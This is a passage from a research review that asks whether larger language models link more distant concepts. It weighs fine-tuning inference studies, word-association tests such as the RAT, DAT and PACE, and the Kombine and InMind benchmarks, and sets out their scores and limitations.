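The model's existing knowledge also limited which links it could form. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers therefore used only very well-known cities.

Four of the five tasks compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, using the same training examples and settings, and GPT-4 did better on all four. On three, both models did about equally well on new examples of the training task itself, so GPT-4's lead didn't simply come from learning that task better. On the fourth, the hidden cities, GPT-4 also predicted distances more accurately, with a typical error of about 180 kilometers, compared with 280 for GPT-3.5.

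This is some evidence that stronger models infer more from scattered facts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size. OpenAI hasn't published the two models' parameter counts, and Treutlein and colleagues warn that the architectures and fine-tuning methods may differ. The models may also have learned different amounts about the world before fine-tuning. The researchers chose the settings by testing only GPT-3.5, so any advantage from that choice would have gone to the weaker model.

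The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on a puzzle with eight hidden values, each either 0 or 1. Each training example showed only whether the sum of four to six of these values was odd or even. After training, the smaller model was better at stating the values, while the larger one was better at using them in some other pieces of code. The researchers used the same training settings for both models, which may have suited one size better than the other.

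### Old bird names and invented categories

Fine-tuning can also affect answers on subjects far from the training examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with obsolete names from an 1838 book. The model then took on a 19th-century persona when asked about other subjects. The effect was much weaker in open models, but that comparison doesn't isolate model size either.

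Clarke and colleagues also found that the effect depended heavily on the rest of the training data. After training on 600 examples with old names, open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gave 19th-century answers at most 10% of the time. When they added 20,000 examples with modern names, the rate rose to more than 70% in conversations that resembled the old-name examples. A weak effect in a smaller model is therefore poor evidence that the model is too small to make the connection.

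Two studies each trained several sizes of one model family on the same examples, but their results suggest different conclusions. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The largest improved on tests in several subjects, while the smallest improved little or got worse. The training solutions included written reasoning, so the result may not apply when models answer without it.

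The other study measured how far a single new fact spreads. People who hear that robins have a certain kind of bone will more readily expect it in sparrows than in whales. To test this in language models, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, invented eight items and grouped them only by the properties they shared. They mixed sentences about the items into further training for Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion. One item in a pair had a property that the text never mentioned for its closest relative. They measured

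induction advantage = log P(close relative's property | item) − average log P(distant items' properties | item)

A positive score means that a property spreads more easily to a close relative than to a distant one. The score tended to fall as the models got larger, although every model saw the same sentences about the items. The researchers suggest that larger models memorize facts so quickly that they have less need to learn the groups. Larger Pythia models did memorize faster, and repeating facts about the items in every training batch probably encouraged memorization. Longer ordinary training before the models saw the new facts raised the score.

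This is evidence against the idea that larger models automatically extend what they learn to more items. But the score is a difference, so it would also fall if larger models spread properties more readily to distant items. Testing the claim about associative reach would require comparing the two terms separately at each model size.

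## Word-association and remote-concept tests

Word-association tests use ordinary concepts such as "beach" and "justice", which are more like social instability and defense spending than birth years are. They also fit the usual meaning of association, which may be what OpenAI had in mind when it credited GPT-4.5 with better "associative thinking". Psychologists designed most of these tests for people, and researchers now give them to language models. But some of the tests give a model a higher score for naming unrelated things, which doesn't require it to find a link between them.

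### Spreading activation and remote associations

In 1975, the psychologists Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus described memory as a network of concepts joined by links of different strengths. Thinking of one concept activates its neighbors, and the activation weakens as it spreads. This could explain why people recognize the word "nurse" faster after reading "doctor". Language models seem to produce similar networks. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) describes work by Abramski and colleagues, who built networks from the word associations of three models. Simulated activation in those networks predicted people's reaction times in a word-recognition task.

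The psychologist Sarnoff Mednick argued in 1962 that creative thinking depends on combining remote associations. In his terms, a person with a steep hierarchy of associations has a few strong, conventional responses to a cue, such as "chair" for "table", while a person with a flat hierarchy has many remote responses of similar strength. If larger models link more distant concepts in this sense, their hierarchies should be flatter.

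### Four tests

In free association, a person or model gives the first words they associate with a cue, and no answer is wrong. Researchers count how many different answers a cue produces and measure how common those answers are among people.

Mednick designed the Remote Associates Test (RAT), which gives three cues and asks for one word that goes with all of them. For "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese". The score is the share of correct answers.

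The Divergent Association Task (DAT) asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. The score is the average semantic distance between the words, multiplied by 100:

DAT = 100 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)), summed over all i ≠ j

Here vᵢ is the embedding of word i, and n is the number of words scored, usually the first seven valid ones. If three words have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, their distances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the score is 80.

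Qiu and Hu (2025), in *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, introduced association chains for language models with a test called PACE (Parallel Association Chain Evaluation). The model writes three 20-word chains from a seed word, and each word should be associated with the one just before it. In a chain that begins "rock", "stone", "pebble", "beach", the score for "beach" is its average distance from the three earlier words. The chain's score is the average of the scores for all words after the seed.

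| Test | Does a high score require a valid link? | Does the model write out steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Free association | No | No |
| RAT | Yes | No |
| DAT | No, unrelated words score best | No, but each word can depend on the earlier ones |
| PACE | The prompt asks for one, but the score doesn't check it | Yes, with a reason for each link |

PACE therefore allows CoT, and Qiu and Hu describe their prompts as allowing it. The prompts for the other tests request only the answer, but a reasoning model can still think before it replies.

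### The first word that comes to mind

Rodriguez and colleagues took 490 cues from a large collection of human associations in which about 100 people had responded to each cue. They gave every cue 100 times to each of three open models, asking for three words each time and analyzing only the first.

The researchers measured a response's typicality by comparing the number of people who gave it with the average number for responses to the same cue. A typicality of 2 means the response was two standard deviations more popular than average.

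| Respondent | Different first words per cue | Average typicality | Answered "sand" to "beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.4 | 1.67 | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.5 | 1.50 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 1.81 | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.4 | 2.56 | 100% |

The largest model gave the most typical and least varied answers. The researchers compare it to a single prototypical person, because it kept giving the most common answer among many people. Raising the temperature, which makes a model more likely to choose less probable tokens, hardly changed this. At the highest temperature tested, Mistral gave 33.8 different answers per cue and Qwen only 2.6.

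In Mednick's terms, Qwen has the steepest hierarchy, which is the opposite of what the claim about size would suggest. But a first association shows only which link is strongest. A model that always answers "sand" to "beach" may still connect beaches with insurance premiums if asked.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of size, because each of the three models comes from a different family. Mistral and Llama are almost the same size, but Mistral gave more than twice as many different answers.

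Post-training can greatly reduce the variety of a model's answers without changing its number of parameters. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) gave the DAT to five models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Across 40 responses, the number of different words fell from 296 to 97 on average, and from 341 to 13 for Llama 3.2 3B.

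### Naming unrelated words

Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4 scored 89.1 on the DAT, higher than 96% of the 8,572 people they compared it with. GPT-3.5 scored 80.8, slightly above the human average. Scores rose roughly with size across the five models in their main comparison, but the models also differed in many other ways.

Chen and Ding also found two reasons to doubt that a high score shows creativity. Rare words tend to have higher semantic distances, and GPT-4's lead shrank when the researchers accounted for word frequency. Lists of nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database also outscored most people and models.

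Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that scores even higher. It picks a random noun from a list of about 42,000, then repeatedly adds the noun with the lowest average similarity to those already picked. The program averaged 94.1, compared with 81.1 for 55 language models and 78.4 for people. The human score is based on one set of embeddings, while the other two scores are averaged over three. On the embeddings used for people, most of the models scored in the 80s, so this difference doesn't explain the models' lead over people.

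A model could also score well by learning one good list. GPT-5.4 had the highest score of the 55 models, and in one set of 40 responses it used "quasar" 39 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked fifth, used "justice" in all 40. Cohere's Command R+ ranked fourteenth but used 351 different words across its 40 lists, while GPT-5.4 used 98.

The larger problem is that the DAT rewards words that have little to do with each other, such as "quasar" and "thimble." The claim that larger models link more distant concepts is about pairs that are far apart but still related, like social instability and defense spending. The program that scored 94.1 can find distant words, but it can't detect whether anything connects them. The task might even be harder for a model that is very good at linking distant concepts, since it would detect connections between words that seem unrelated to others.

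A variant called the Conditional DAT requires every noun to be associated with a cue. For the cue "rock", good answers include "guitar", "geology" and "cradle". The researchers kept a model's score only if its words were clearly closer to the cue than random nouns were. Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters all scored between 68 and 70, so requiring relevance did not reveal an advantage for the largest. But the test measures relevance by embedding similarity, so a noun with a valid but distant connection to the cue gets a low relevance score.

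### Scores within model families

Schapiro and colleagues studied whether the tests predict creative work. They did not set out to measure whether scores grow with model size, but their published scores cover several sizes of the same model families. The DAT scores below use the same embeddings as the human average of 78.4.

| Model | DAT | PACE | RAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81.2 | 0.586 | 0% |
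| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.1 | 0.711 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.5 | 0.701 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.7 | 0.713 | 83% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 83.3 | 0.694 | 40% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 81.4 | 0.606 | 47% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 85.2 | 0.658 | 70% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 85.0 | 0.725 | 90% |

The Llama model with 70 billion parameters did not score higher on the DAT than the one with 8 billion, so the trend that Chen and Ding saw across unrelated models doesn't hold for these two models.

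The PACE scores of the two Llama models rose only slightly from 8 to 70 billion parameters. Qiu and Hu found that larger Qwen models tended to score higher than smaller ones of the same version. Newer versions also did better, and the 72-billion-parameter model from Qwen 2 was comparable to the 14-billion-parameter one from Qwen 2.5. An updated release of DeepSeek V3 scored 0.763, while the original, which is the same size, scored 0.748. That difference is larger than the one between the two Llama models. Because PACE measures only distance, a model could raise its score by ignoring the instructions and writing unrelated words.

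Of the three tests, only the Remote Associates Test (RAT) requires a valid link, and it is also the only one on which scores rose steadily with model size in both families. Llama 3.1 70B solved 25 of the 30 problems, and the 8-billion-parameter version solved 15. The Llama models have no reasoning mode, and the prompt allowed only a one-word answer, so this improvement came without written reasoning. The smallest model scored zero, which may be partly because it had trouble with the instructions.

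The scores of OpenAI's models suggest that the size gap depends on whether models reason before answering. GPT-4.1, which also has no reasoning mode, scored 97%, while its cheaper mini and nano versions scored 80% and 47%. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which normally reason first, all scored between 93% and 97%. However, the study doesn't report its reasoning settings, and DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, scored only 60%.

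These RAT results are evidence for the claim, but the links are short. "Ice" joins "cream", "skate" and "water" because "ice cream", "ice skate" and "ice water" are common phrases. The model can search for a word that goes with all three cues at once, without following a chain. In this respect the RAT resembles Greenblatt's sums of two facts, which Claude Opus 4.5 handled far better than chains.

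Better recall could also explain much of the improvement. If a model has to recall all three phrases independently to solve a problem, raising its recall of each phrase from 79% to 94% would raise the share of problems it solves from 50% to 83%. Nobody checked whether the models knew the separate phrases. The problems also come from a set published in 2003, so larger models may have memorized more of the answers.

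In their main analysis, Schapiro and colleagues compared test scores with three benchmarks of creative writing. They then removed the part of each writing score that they could predict from general ability, measured with a set of exam-style questions called MMLU-Pro.

| Test | Correlation with creative writing | After controlling for general ability |
|---|---|---|
| DAT | 0.49 to 0.76 | 0.39 to 0.68, significant on all three benchmarks |
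| PACE | 0.71 to 0.76 | 0.30 to 0.52, significant on two |
| RAT | 0.44 to 0.62 | 0.08 to 0.28, significant on none |

The RAT thus mostly tracks general ability. A model still has to find the word that joins the cues, but we can't tell from rising scores whether larger models link more distant concepts or have just improved generally. The DAT predicted creative writing best, but it did not predict whether a model gives varied answers when asked the same open-ended question repeatedly.

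### Building a path between unrelated things

A more direct test of the claim would present two distant concepts and ask for a valid connection. Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues introduced such a benchmark, Kombine, in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), and have since extended it to models as recent as GPT-6 Astra. They chose 283 well-known items from Wikidata, including bread, democracy and inflation, and paired items from different fields.

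In the association task, a model has to connect two concepts with a series of true statements, and it writes as many of these paths as it can. For example, Claude Opus 5 linked radio to the Milky Way: radio stations aired the song "Vincent", the song is a tribute to Vincent van Gogh, Van Gogh painted *The Starry Night*, and the painting's swirls depict the Milky Way.

Claude Haiku 4.5 judges whether each statement in a path is true. A path with any false statement scores zero. For a valid path, the association score is the average of its validity score, a score for the average semantic distance between neighboring items, and a score for how much the path differs from other responses.

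On average, 59% of the paths from 35 models were valid, compared with 22% of those from 75 people recruited online. People's scores may understate what they can do, because items they skipped counted as zero. The judge may also have accepted some false paths, because it was instructed to accept plausible relations even if it couldn't verify them.

Kombine does not test associative reach as defined here, because models write out the path step by step. The researchers also left the models' reasoning settings at their defaults. A model without a reasoning mode would still have to choose its first step based on the destination, since the song "Vincent" would be an odd first step unless the path led to the stars. But the scores don't measure that choice separately.

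The association scores do not follow size across open models. The parameter counts below are the developers' figures.

| Model | Total parameters | Valid paths | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 70% | 45.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 57% | 36.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 billion | 47% | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 40% | 26.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 36% | 24.3 |
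| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 34% | 21.9 |

The mixture-of-experts design of the three largest models could be part of the reason. But Llama 3.3 70B did much better than Qwen 2.5 72B, even though they are nearly the same size and both use all their parameters for every token. Commercial models give conflicting results too. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 51.4 to 42.6, while Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro by 48.3 to 39.5.

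Invalid paths count as zero for distance, so dividing a model's published distance score by its share of valid paths gives the approximate average distance between neighboring items in its valid paths. This average is between 0.63 and 0.71 for every model and about 0.63 for people. The best models made fewer false statements than the worst, but their steps were not noticeably longer. This fits the explanation that higher scores come from better recall rather than from linking more distant concepts.

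Still, a model that can build more valid paths between distant items is more useful for finding connections, whatever the reason. Schapiro and colleagues found that models with more original paths also did better on several measures of analogy and blending, which they consider consistent with Mednick's theory. But invalid paths get no points for originality, so the correlation partly reflects accuracy.

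Kombine's blending task requires more abstraction because the model has to name a structure that two items share, then combine the items into a new concept. For photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous carbohydrate structure with air pockets made by living gas exchange, which describes bread but not photosynthesis. Models struggled mainly with finding the shared structure. They found a valid one only 43% of the time, but when they did, 97% of the resulting concepts were coherent.

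On this task, GPT-5.6 Sol found a valid structure for 83% of the pairs, GPT-4o mini for 17% and Phi-4 for 7%. Phi-4 is by far the smallest open model in the association table, so its low score fits the claim that larger models link more distant concepts. But models such as Sol can reason before they answer and Phi-4 can't, which could also explain the gap. Validity is partly a matter of opinion. One of the researchers rated 60 analogies and blends without seeing the three AI judges' verdicts, and agreed with the majority verdict 66% of the time.

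The word tests are a poor substitute for Kombine. In the study of semantic distance tests, the DAT, PACE and RAT all correlated with overall Kombine scores, at 0.58 to 0.70. After the researchers controlled for general ability, none of the correlations was significant, although that analysis included only 18 models.

### Cats and lilies

InMind is a benchmark of 125 tasks in which an AI assistant must connect a question to something the user mentioned earlier. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat owner who asks whether lilies would make a good centerpiece. The assistant should warn against them because many lilies are poisonous to cats, but the owner mentioned the cat weeks earlier, not in the question.

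Each task pairs a personal fact with a later question whose answer depends on it. The researchers removed pairs that shared obvious words or had similar embeddings, and experts checked that a real connection remained. The researchers then placed 38 other conversation sessions between the fact and the question.

Many assistants store such facts in an external database. When a question arrives, a search program looks for stored notes that resemble it and passes them to the language model. This retrieval is separate from the model's recall of facts from its parameters. The researchers tested six memory systems and some simpler search methods, using GPT-5 mini to write all the answers.

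| How GPT-5 mini got the personal fact | Correct answers to the indirect question |
|---|---|
| Researchers put it in the prompt | 84.0% |
| Best search method | 16.0% |
| A file of notes that the model always sees | 68.8% |

These low search scores mostly reflect failures of memory retrieval, not of association. With the best search method, the system correctly answered 97.6% of direct questions about the fact, so the fact was still stored. But for the indirect questions, no search method gave GPT-5 mini the fact in more than 12% of cases. The search program looked for text similar to the question, and a note about a cat is not similar to a question about lilies. In one recorded case, a system could state that the user was allergic to tree nuts but then recommended macarons, which normally contain almond flour.

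In these failures, the language model never received the fact it needed, so the cause differs from that of a compositionality gap. The two look much alike from the outside because the assistant has the fact but doesn't use it. Only the 16% of tasks that GPT-5 mini failed with the fact in its prompt could be failures of association, and some of those may have failed because the model lacked background knowledge, such as that lilies are poisonous to cats.

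The scoring behind the 84% success rate is also somewhat lenient. With one search method, the model received the fact in only 0.8% of cases, yet 9.6% of its answers counted as correct, perhaps because a general answer about lilies can mention pets anyway. The scoring doesn't penalize unnecessary warnings, and GPT-5 mini both wrote and judged the answers.

A single fact links the cat and the lilies, although a search program treats them as far apart. Veterinary advice states that fact directly, so a model may have seen the two together many times in training. Public sources state the connection for 113 of InMind's 125 tasks. InMind tests links across large semantic distances but, unlike SOCRATES, doesn't filter out concepts that appear together in training data.

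InMind's main results come from one answering model, GPT-5 mini, so they can't show whether larger models link more distant concepts. They also don't isolate answers given without reasoning, since GPT-5 mini can reason before it replies and work through a connection in the reply. But InMind selects distant pairs with measures that don't come from the answering model, so the same questions could be used to test several sizes of one model family. That test would put the fact in the prompt and allow only a one-word answer.
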